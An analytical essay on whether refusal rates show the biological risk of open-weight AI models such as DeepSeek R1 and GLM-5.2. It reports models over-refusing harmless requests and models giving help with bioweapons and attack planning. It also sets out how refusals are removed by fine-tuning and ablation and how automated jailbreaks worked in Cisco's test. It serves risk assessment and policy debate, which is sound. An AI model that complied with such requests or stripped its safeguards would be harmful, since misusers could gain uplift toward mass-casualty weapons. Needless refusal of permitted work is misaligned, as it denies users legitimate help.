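# Why refusal rates say little about the biological risk of open-weight models

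## Open weights, refusals and biological capability

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, can be downloaded, run and altered by anyone. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China release such models, as do Meta and OpenAI in the United States. AI models can help with biology, including biology that could help a person make a weapon, so evaluators test how models respond to dangerous requests. They often measure the refusal rate, the share of a set of requests that a model declines to answer. Press reports have used these rates to rank models, and have claimed that a DeepSeek model did worst.

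Suppose two models that anyone can download are given the same hundred biology questions. Model A refuses 95 of them and Model B refuses four. Those refusal rates are little help in judging which model is more dangerous.

The count doesn't measure whether B's 96 answers were any good, or what A would have written if it hadn't refused. If A is more capable in biology and someone who downloads it can stop it from refusing, A may be the riskier model, even though B answered more questions. If both models ran only as chat services under their developers' control, B would be a fair first guess for the riskier one.

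Open-weight models are widely used. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. Downloads are a rough guide to use, since nobody can see what happens to a file afterwards. The researchers write that DeepSeek's models appealed to users because they were free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs.

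### What refusal training changes

A model is a network of simple units in layers, and its weights are mostly the strengths of the connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers set those strengths. The first is the main training run, or pre-training. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model holds a broad range of information, including a good deal of biology, because its training text comes from all over the internet.

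Post-training follows the main training run. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the ones they don't. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Post-training can also add skill. Bengio and colleagues note that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from this stage and from extra computing at the time of use, so a model's abilities don't all come from the main run.

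*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies which found that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and others which found that this knowledge is hard to remove later. Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request and isn't really designed to remove knowledge, so the facts behind a possible answer mostly stay in the model.

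Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for those facts inside the network. They took pairs of statements that differed only in their subject, such as one placing Paris in France and one placing Seattle there. They ran a model on the false statement, replaced one piece of its internal state with the matching piece from its run on the true one, and checked whether its verdict moved from "false" towards "true". If it did, that spot held some of the relevant knowledge. They repeated the swap at every layer and every word to map where the knowledge was stored, so that they could compare a model's map before and after post-training.

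For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the two maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Internal states copied from the earlier model nearly always worked in the later one, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds some new ones.

These were simple facts about cities, numbers and Spanish vocabulary, in models with seven or eight billion weights, so the finding may not hold for virology in a model many times larger. A fact can also stay in the same place in a model while becoming easier or harder to use. Still, the finding fits the usual account of refusal training, which the biosecurity explainer *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* sums up as "behavioral, not epistemic". A developer who wants to change what a model knows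 has to start earlier, for instance with data filtering, which leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

Further training (fine-tuning) or direct editing of the weights (ablation) can remove a model's refusals, and there is good evidence that this often happens after release. Only one capable person or group needs to do it, because others can then copy and run the altered version.

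The largest open-weight models, however, take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They therefore expect the risk from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Bengio and colleagues add that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove a model's safeguards.

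### Who controls which safeguard

Trained refusals are a model-level safeguard. They are stored in the weights, so every downloaded copy includes them, and anyone who modifies the weights can change them. System-level safeguards are separate from the model, and whoever hosts it runs them. They include input and output filters, monitoring for patterns of misuse, and bans on abusive accounts. This distinction matches the one between a model and the product built around it. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

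| Where the model runs | Trained refusals | Filters, monitoring and account bans | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service run by the developer | Developer controls them and can retrain the model | Developer controls them | Developer can withdraw the model or restore an older version |
| Open-weight model hosted by another company | Developer sets them before release; the host can alter its copy | Host controls them; developer can ask for cooperation | Host decides for its own service |
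| Copy on private hardware | Developer sets them before release; the holder can alter the copy | None, unless the holder installs them | Nobody but the holder |

Even in the top row, control does not guarantee success. Bengio and colleagues report that people who try to get past safeguards still succeed at a high rate. But a developer who runs the service can notice the attempt, patch the weakness and close the account. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that such measures need control over access to the model, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights. The study is about hacking ability, but the point about access holds for any subject.

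The middle row covers a range of cases. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes companies that specialise in hosting models from general cloud providers that rent out machines. A specialised host knows which models it is running, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with it. A customer who rents a bare machine and loads the weights is much closer to the bottom row. A user whom a careful host turns away can download the same weights and run them elsewhere, if they have access to the hardware.

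Developers sometimes publish filters alongside the weights. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) rates these as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but trivial for anyone more sophisticated to disable. OpenAI took the same view of its own open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, and warned that companies building on them may need to add safeguards to match the "system-level protections" of its hosted products. OpenAI called the accompanying document a model card (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025) rather than a system card because other people would be building the systems.

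### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when they wrote. OpenAI could not have taken back the downloaded copies, whatever evaluators found in the model.

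A platform can remove a model from its site, which slows the model's spread and makes it harder for many casual users to get. However, copies that people have already downloaded still work, and their holders can share them. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Tse and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry, in which a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

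A developer has to judge how dangerous a model is before release, using the methods available at the time. If somebody finds a much better way of using the model two years later, they can still apply it to the released weights.

### Capability, uplift and marginal risk

Arguments about biological risk rely on four terms that are easy to confuse. An example with baker's yeast shows how they differ. Suppose a student's yeast culture has stopped growing, and the student asks a model why.

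Latent capability is what a skilled user can get a model to do when it does not refuse, whether or not the model shows this ability by default. A model that refuses every question containing the word "culture" may still be able to work out that a student added yeast to broth that was too hot, and its refusals would not reveal this. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues want developers to assess latent capability, up to the most that a well-resourced user could extract, instead of the model's behaviour as released.

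Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's best performance. The model may guess badly when asked in one line about dying yeast, but find the fault when given the student's lab notes and more time to reason. A low score can therefore result from a weak model or from too little elicitation. AISI said in its 2026 hacking study that its results probably understated the open-weight models' abilities slightly because it had made no special effort at elicitation.

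Uplift is how much further a person gets with the model than with other available resources, such as web search. Suppose twenty students try to grow yeast with web search and the model, and another twenty try with web search alone. If fifteen students in the first group and twelve in the second have healthy cultures after a week, the uplift is three students in twenty. Uplift can be zero even with an excellent model if the students ask the wrong questions or spill the broth. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers often measure uplift on similarly harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, because national security laws and weapons treaties make direct studies hazardous to run.

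Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that of models and sources already available. If a new open-weight model helps students culture yeast no better than last year's open-weight model did, its release adds hardly any successful yeast growers, even if both models help far more than web search. The same comparison, applied to a harmful outcome, gives the marginal risk.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for assessing the risk that open models add to existing risk. An analyst using it names the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, shows what open models add, considers how easily society could defend against the addition, and states the assumptions. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. In their view, these gaps left the added risk neither demonstrated nor ruled out.

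Measuring only the risk each release adds to the one before it can hide growth in total risk. Each increase can look acceptable, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increments may compound into a large overall risk.

### Why biology is dual-use

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or misuse it. Vaccine laboratories routinely work out why experiments failed, and the same skill would help someone trying to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues list drug discovery, diagnostics and protein design among the fields that AI assistance could speed up, and they see no easy way to restrict harmful uses without hampering legitimate research.

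A question about growing cells seldom reveals why somebody is asking, so a cautious model will decline some harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Model A's 95 refusals might reflect good judgment, or A might be refusing to help students with microbiology homework. The count can also overstate how often a model withholds content, because some replies warn the user or seem to decline but then supply the content anyway (hedged compliance), and a careless scorer will mark them as refusals.

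Capability scores are also a limited measure of biological risk. Hospitals and drug companies want models that score highly in biology, so a high score alone doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a useful one. Producing a pathogen also takes more than knowledge. Some experts argue that the equipment, regulated materials and complicated procedures involved would still stop most novices, however much help they got from a model.

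People disagree on how to compare the two models. Some compare refusals, arguing that most people run a model unmodified, so the one that readily answers dangerous questions makes more help available to more people. Others argue that latent capability is the thing to measure, because anyone determined enough can get a version without refusals. A third group doubts that either a refusal rate or a test score shows what a person could do in a laboratory.

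## The case for judging models by their refusals

The best-known claim of this kind came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In early February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei told Jordan Schneider on the podcast ChinaTalk that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. A DeepSeek model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", he said, in that it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information.

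Immediately after calling DeepSeek's model the worst, Amodei added that he didn't think the models of the time, including DeepSeek's, were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the year after. Earlier in the interview, Schneider had asked when governments would start to worry about open-weight releases. Amodei answered that the most important thing is how powerful a model is, and that a weak model is no concern whether its weights are public or not.

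Amodei gave no figures. He didn't name the version Anthropic had tested, say how many questions it was asked, or describe how other models had done. "Worst" referred to the model's lack of blocks, so it's hard to tell from the interview how good its answers were.

### The figures Anthropic gave Congress

In September 2025, Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, answered written questions from members of the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) describes a test of R1-0528, a slightly modified R1 that DeepSeek had released in May. Anthropic asked it 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, all of which specialists had rated as "concerning". R1-0528 refused four of them, and two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

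Haley Stevens, a member of the committee, had written in her question that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". But by Clark's count, the two Claude models answered 11 and 12 of the 24, or about half. R1-0528 usually answered, and the gap is probably too wide to be luck even with so few questions. Clark didn't say whether the Claude models had run with the filters that Anthropic puts around its products, so it is hard to know how much of the gap came from refusal training.

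Clark conceded, much as Amodei had, that Anthropic had found the R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks". R1-0528 had done about as well as the original R1 in Anthropic's biology tests. But he worried that a model with so few safeguards could still help people with harmful projects that a better-protected model would refuse to assist.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and both men cited the results while arguing for tighter controls on chip exports. That doesn't make the results wrong. Anthropic had good reason not to publish the questions, but outsiders can't check how it chose them or whether the 20 answers from R1-0528 were useful.

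### How Cisco's test got mixed in

Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had published another test of DeepSeek R1 about a week before most of the coverage of Amodei's interview. They took 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They then ran a program that automatically searched for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past a model's safeguards, and it found one for all 50 prompts.

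This was a general safety test that measured how well the models' refusals held up under attack, whereas Clark's figures are counts of questions refused. The American models varied widely. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26% of the requests, and SecurityWeek reported rates between 36% and 96% for the other models. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, had the 96% rate, and OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 86%. One of HarmBench's seven categories covers chemical and biological subjects. R1, Llama and GPT-4o did equally badly in that category, but 50 prompts spread over seven categories leave only about seven for each.

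The coverage left out much of this. Dyos (2025), in the Fortune article *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, gave o1-preview's 26% as the only comparison, which made R1 look like an outlier among models that mostly refused. TechCrunch's report on Amodei's interview, *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’ on a critical bioweapons data safety test*, also covered Cisco's test. Some readers then quoted Cisco's percentages as the results of Anthropic's bioweapons test. The mistake was easy to make because Amodei had given no numbers and both tests covered DeepSeek models.

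| Test | Subject | What the testers counted | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as Amodei told ChinaTalk | Hard-to-find information about biological weapons | Not published | "No blocks whatsoever" | No figures |
| Anthropic, as Clark told Congress | 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons | Questions refused | 4 | 13 and 12 |
| Cisco | 50 harmful requests of many kinds | Requests for which an automated attack worked | 100% | 26% (o1-preview), 86% (GPT-4o), 96% (Llama 3.1 405B) |

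Only Clark's row has refusal figures for biological weapons. They support the claim that one DeepSeek model refused far fewer questions on the subject than two Claude models did, which is narrower than the claim in the headlines.

### GLM-5.2 and the shrinking gap in capability

The answer people could give to all of this in 2025, that DeepSeek's models weren't good enough at biology to matter, has become weaker. Steven Adler, who had led research on dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, wrote in Lawfare in May 2025 that the world could no longer count on AI systems being too weak to do serious harm, and asked what would happen once a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" was widely available.

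By August 2026, the safety nonprofit SaferAI had compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, with two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind them in hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

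The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed its own assessment of GLM-5.2 in July. It judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. It also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison. Two separate evaluators had therefore described GLM-5.2 as close behind the leading models and much more likely to answer such questions.

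However, SaferAI's biology tasks were dual-use. Many may have been things a vaccine researcher would want help with, so a model that did all of them would not necessarily help with a weapon. Doing all of these tasks is less alarming than R1-0528's 20 answers to questions that specialists had picked out as concerning. Compliant models can also be useful. The Next Web reports that the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. A model that refuses most hacking questions would have been of little use there.

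Anthropic made a similar complaint about Z.AI's next model a month later, this time about hacking alone. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against "safeguarded Claude models". That wording suggests the Claude models had filters around them. If so, the test compared an open-weight model with a product made up of a model and its filters. But Fasano and colleagues also reported on capability, finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, which is a stronger claim than Amodei had been able to make about DeepSeek and biology.

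*Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (bdnews24.com, 2026) cites a September 2026 BBC report that security researchers had got two Kimi models, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, to give advice on biological weapons. Moonshot said that its own tests had shown a "high refusal rate".

### Why willingness matters

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". The reasoning is that a model's capability limits how much it can help someone, while its refusals determine how much of that help they get. On this view, a slightly weaker model that answers everything gives more help than a stronger one that refuses.

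By Clark's figures, R1-0528 answered 20 questions and the Claude models 11 and 12. If every answer had been equally useful, R1-0528 would have given 1.7 to 1.8 times as much help. Its answers would have had to be only 55% to 60% as useful as Claude's for the total help to be equal. This estimate is crude because one answer can be more useful than all the others together, and Clark didn't score usefulness. But it shows that a somewhat less capable model can still give more help in practice.

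The argument gets stronger as models become more alike in capability. Biology is dual-use, so every developer that makes a model good at it also gives the model some dangerous skill. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind, any lead in capability soon disappears, but a developer's decision about refusals doesn't change by itself. On this view, a ranking by capability mostly shows which model is newest, while a ranking by refusals shows what developers chose to do about the dangerous skill.

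Amodei's side could reply that a model's willingness matters only once its capability is high enough, and in early 2025 he thought it wasn't. A refusal rate can therefore support a claim about danger only alongside a capability finding, which the assessments of GLM-5.2 included and most of the headlines about DeepSeek left out.

### Unmodified models and small obstacles

The rest of the case is that most people use a model as they find it. Many of them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* pointed out, have neither the skill nor the motive to remove its safeguards. Many also use open-weight models through an app or a website instead of downloading them, so they get the refusals that the developer trained unless the host has altered its copy. Few people have the hardware to run the largest models themselves, which fits what Amodei told ChinaTalk, that any model, open or closed, has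 to run on somebody's cloud, though this is an exaggeration for small models that can run on a laptop.

But nearly everyone who asks a model about microbes is harmless, so it doesn't help much to know that nearly everyone leaves the refusals in place. The argument holds only if some of the few dangerous people leave them in place too. There is a little evidence that they do. According to the bdnews24.com report, Anthropic had recently detected and disrupted attempts to use one of its own models to support work on biological weapons. Whoever made those attempts was using a closed, monitored service when they could have downloaded an open-weight model that refused less. However, Anthropic could catch them only because they were on its service. Nobody would count someone who did the same thing with a downloaded model, so such cases can't show which behaviour is more common.

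A refusal might also stop people who could get past it with some effort. Suppose 100 people who mean harm ask a model for help, and it refuses them all. Perhaps 60 give up, 25 try another model and 15 look for a version without refusals. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be very different. But if the group that gives up is at all large, the refusal has done some good, even though the others could still get an answer. Someone acting on an angry impulse may have calmed down a week later, and someone who isn't sure the project is possible may take the refusal as a reason to drop it.

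A model that answers harmful requests can also do harm even if every reply contains only information already on the web. Over a long conversation, its replies can correct a person's mistakes, talk them out of their doubts, and treat the whole plan as reasonable. A model that refuses at the start provides neither the information nor the encouragement.

If every capable model refuses, most of the 25 who try another model will fail, but if one model answers, they only have to find it. The worst model in a ranking therefore deserves attention, since the average matters little to someone who is free to choose. But once everyone has access to a capable model that answers these requests, a second one of about the same ability adds little risk, however few requests it refuses. Under this argument, the danger of GLM-5.2's refusal record depends partly on whether people already had an equally capable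 model that refused as few requests.

### What a developer can answer for

A developer can decide which requests a model should decline, test whether it does, and try again if it doesn't, so it is fair to hold the developer accountable for refusals. Outsiders can check them too, and Cisco's whole assessment cost less than $50.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how refusal tests can help a developer fix a model before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, got early access to the new OpenAI model in October 2026. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's tests, a problem that comparable versions of earlier models had not had. SecureBio told OpenAI, and before the model's release on 17 November, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in that test.

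SecureBio found no clear jump in the model's biological capability over earlier models, so someone looking only at capability would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The refusal test revealed a real fault that OpenAI could fix. The public would have had some protection anyway, because every version with its full set of filters refused the requests throughout. A downloaded open-weight model lacks those filters, so its trained refusals matter more when someone runs it as shipped, and the developer has to find any fault before release.

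Closed models also fail such tests. The Next Web reports that the research nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those companies can still patch their models for every user, which a developer cannot do after publishing a model's weights.

### Refusals as a sign of other precautions

Missing refusals might be a sign that a developer has also skipped less visible work, such as testing what the model could do in expert hands. Clark told Congress that DeepSeek, unlike the major American developers, had published no policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous capabilities, and hadn't disclosed what testing it did, if any. The Next Web reports that Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

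This is suggestive but not strong evidence. A company may test a model and not publish the results. It may also have left refusals out on purpose, because its customers find them annoying or because it expects people to add their own protections. Z.AI fits the argument poorly because it co-wrote the risk management framework by Tse and colleagues, which asks developers of open-weight models to assess latent capability. Someone at the company had evidently thought about the problem, whatever it did for GLM-5.2.

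Cisco suggested another explanation for R1's results, that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but didn't test it. DeepSeek might simply have put little work into refusals, as one reader commented under Cisco's article. If so, the results were much better evidence of DeepSeek's priorities at the time than of how dangerous the model was.

A high refusal rate is also an unreliable sign that a developer took other precautions. Refusal training is visible, so a developer could do it well to get good press and skip the rest. A low refusal rate may still be a reason to ask a developer what else it left out.

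### Whom would a refusal stop?

The Next Web quotes Papadatos as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He didn't conclude that Z.AI should have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more. If trained refusals stayed in place after release, a developer could safely publish a dangerous model by training enough refusals into it. Papadatos evidently doesn't expect them to last, and there's good reason to agree with him, since people often remove refusals from released weights.

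Ranking open-weight models by their refusals makes sense only if refusals stop many would-be misusers, even though these people could remove the refusals themselves or download a copy from someone who already has. They would also have to give up without trying a model that refuses less. And at least some of them would have to be able to do something dangerous with the answer, since otherwise the refusal prevents very little.

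Those conditions conflict to some extent. A refusal is most likely to stop people with little skill, patience or determination, but making a biological weapon takes a good deal of all three. Someone with a team and a year to spend would be unlikely to give up because of a refusal. The case is strongest for people between these extremes, such as a trained biologist who knows little about AI models, or someone with the skill to cause harm but weak resolve. If there are many such people, the difference between four refusals and 13 could matter a great deal, even when anyone can download the weights.

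## The case for judging released weights by their capability

A refusal can only stop someone whose copy of the model still refuses. The case for judging open-weight models by capability starts from that fact and runs roughly as follows:

1. People who have a model's weights can remove its refusals.
2. One person's altered copy can serve everyone else.
3. Removing the refusals leaves most of the model's capability intact.
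4. So what a determined person can get from a released model depends on its capability, and hardly at all on how often it refused when it came out.

Amodei makes this argument briefly when he remarks that a model's power matters most. Adler (2025) makes the same point about safeguards in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, where he writes that there is "no permanent way to apply safety limitations" to a freely downloadable model. Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

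### Can people remove the refusals?

AISI wrote in its July 2026 hacking study that refusal training is "often easily reversible with access to the weights". This was a general remark about safeguards, not a result of the study. AISI's testers had little need to remove safeguards because the open-weight models they tested rarely refused.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI further trained a near-final version of the model until it refused almost none of the unsafe requests it received (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

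OpenAI's researchers aren't typical, but other people have also removed refusals from models. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports a trial in which Tech Against Terrorism sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models. Two were altered versions that third parties had put online. One complied with every request and the other with 89%, so the removal of refusals isn't always complete.

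Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo any safeguard, including refusals, so developers can only hope to make removal burdensome. Researchers who design such defences often report that their defences withstand long attacks, but other teams have then broken those defences with much shorter ones. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

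The main uncertainty is how well refusals resist removal in the largest models. Hadley says that refusals get harder to remove as models grow, although researchers have removed them from Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Moonshot published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and when Hadley wrote, nobody outside the company could say whether its refusals would be harder to remove. The record so far gives little reason to expect that they would be.

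### One copy for everyone

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the company 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for models that people had deliberately altered to remove refusals. It found 3,471 such models published between January 2024 and March 2026, not counting repackaged copies. Other users had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times, mostly in compressed forms that run on ordinary computers. Only 24% of the people who altered models also repackaged them, so most copies are in other people's accounts and remain available if the original is deleted.

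The supply is more concentrated than it looks from those numbers. Three accounts had made 52% of the repackaged copies, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. A platform that acted against a handful of accounts could probably make altered models harder for casual users to find, at least for a while.

A more serious gap in premise 2 is that many of the models people copy are small. About 41% of the entries had three to eight billion weights, because models of that size fit on a laptop. In biology, people worry about altered copies of the best model, and an altered copy of a small model is no substitute for one. 10a Labs also counted models rather than users, so a model that nobody downloaded counts as much as a popular one.

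### What a model loses along with its refusals

In OpenAI's test, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss could keep its scores on general benchmarks, such as a test of advanced science questions, after it had stopped refusing. Removing refusals would not matter much if it ruined the model.

Another biology test asks for long written answers on sensitive subjects. The version of gpt-oss with its refusals in place scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, including training in biology, the model did better than human experts. Some of that gain was new skill rather than ability the refusals had hidden, but it would still have been badly wrong to treat the zero as a measure of what the model knew.

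The company that built the model did this work carefully. Hadley warns that removing refusals can degrade a very large model, and that altered models can behave quite differently from the originals, but gives no figure for the loss. There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how much ability in biology the altered copies in circulation have lost, and compressing them to fit small machines may reduce it further. A poorly altered model could answer every question but get the difficult ones wrong. Such a model would give a misuser no uplift and might waste months of their time.

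Someone with the weights can also make a model better at biology than it was on release. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Even after training with OpenAI's best methods, gpt-oss fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It also did worse on most tests than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results, which measured what the model could do after the company's own staff had removed its refusals.

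Premise 3 therefore looks sound when skilled people alter the model and uncertain when others do. That is enough to support the conclusion if one skilled person shares the altered model, as people do according to premise 2.

### Where the two rankings cross

The conclusion applies to a determined person. Wallace and colleagues say refusal tests have a "key flaw" because they examine only the released version of a model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says a worst-case assessment of open weights has to consider malicious fine-tuning. Both are concerned with the worst case. Hadley and Papadatos put more emphasis on which requests a model will comply with. A calculation shows when each side is right.

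Let *c* be the chance that a willing model gives a misuser help that matters, *r* the refusal rate, and *s* the share of misusers who have an altered copy. People with an altered copy meet no refusals, so their chance of getting help is *c*. Everyone else gets help only if the model doesn't refuse, which gives them a chance of *c*(1 − *r*). Averaging over the two groups gives:

expected help = *sc* + (1 − *s*)*c*(1 − *r*) = *c*[1 − *r*(1 − *s*)]

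In an example with invented numbers, Model X is weak and seldom refuses (*c* = 0.2, *r* = 0.1), while Model Y is capable and refuses nearly everything (*c* = 0.7, *r* = 0.95).

| Share of misusers with an altered copy (*s*) | Misusers per 100 who get help from X | Misusers per 100 who get help from Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.22 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 37 |
| 1 | 20 | 70 |

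If no misusers have an altered copy, X helps about five times as many of them as Y, and ranking the models by refusals puts them in the right order. Y helps three and a half times as many as X if every misuser has one. The refusal ranking becomes wrong when the share of misusers with an altered copy, *s*, passes only about 0.22.

That threshold depends heavily on the gap in capability. If X's *c* rises to 0.6, making it nearly as capable as Y, the order doesn't flip until *s* reaches about 0.83. This supports the earlier argument that refusals matter more as models become more alike. The difference in risk beyond the threshold is also smaller, because Y can help at most 70 misusers in 100, compared with X's 60.

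Some comparisons involve no trade-off. GLM-5.2 has a poor refusal record, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. An open-weight model that is less capable than GLM-5.2 and refuses more would rank as less risky at every value of *s*. The two sides disagree only about pairs like X and Y, where the more capable model also refuses more.

The formula also treats each model as if it were the only one. Suppose X is already public when Y's developer is deciding whether to release. Misusers who can get altered copies will switch to Y, which raises their chance of getting help from 0.2 to 0.7. The rest will stay with X, which refuses them less. Releasing Y therefore adds 0.5*s* to the expected help, and Y's refusal rate doesn't appear in that sum. Y's refusals keep the increase from being larger, but making them stricter would achieve nothing,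 because the people refused already have X.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula assumes that altered copies lose no capability. That assumption isn't critical for this pair, because Y's *c* would have to fall by more than two-thirds before an altered Y was no better than an altered X.

It also assumes that a refusal is final, which is often false. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. They got this help from hosted services, where *s* was zero. For a persistent user, the effective refusal rate is lower than the rate measured by asking each question once.

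The formula also gives everyone the same *c*, though a trained biologist would ask better questions and get more out of the answers. And it leaves out whether a person who gets "help that matters" could do anything with it.

Finally, *s* may differ between the two models. People can more easily get an altered copy of a small model that runs on a laptop than of one that needs a rack of specialised chips, and a common objection is based on this difference.

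### Are the best models too big to run?

The objection is that the open-weight models most capable in biology are also the largest, and few people who would misuse one could afford to run it. If so, *s* stays close to zero for the models that matter, and their refusals keep working.

A model the size of Kimi K3 is too large for an individual to run on home hardware. Hadley accepts this but calls it "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". If somebody with the necessary machines runs an altered version as a paid service in a country that tolerates it, everyone else needs only an account. This already happens on a smaller scale. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a model with its refusals removed and now sells access to it.

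Serving these models isn't especially expensive either. AISI estimated that one of its long hacking tests cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 for the Claude models it used. Those developers serve many customers, so a private operator would pay more per question, but the prices suggest that someone who could rent the machines wouldn't need a government's budget.

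Small models also catch up with larger ones. The research group Epoch AI calculated from 2025 data that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world had been 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Epoch AI also estimates that since January 2026, open-weight models of any size have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. By these figures, the size of the best models delays the arrival of their capabilities on consumer hardware by some months, perhaps a year or more.

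Delay has some value, and a hosted service is also easier to find and shut down than a file on somebody's laptop. Hadley wants the companies that rent out computing for AI to check on customers who run altered models at scale, which would restore a little of the control a developer gives up at release. But that protection would come from the hosts, not from the developer's refusal training.

### What is known about *s*

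No one seems to have measured what share of misusers have altered copies, and it would be hard to do because people can run these models offline on their own machines. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, gives only anecdotes, such as a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bombing. It does report that supply has grown quickly, with Hugging Face listing more than 6,000 models altered by one common method, compared with about 600 in 2024.

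10a Labs examined 1,643 applications that people had built with altered models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning people designed them for things like hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, followed by security tools and document processing. Biology isn't among the categories the company lists. So some malicious people go to the trouble of using altered models, though this doesn't show what share of malicious people do so.

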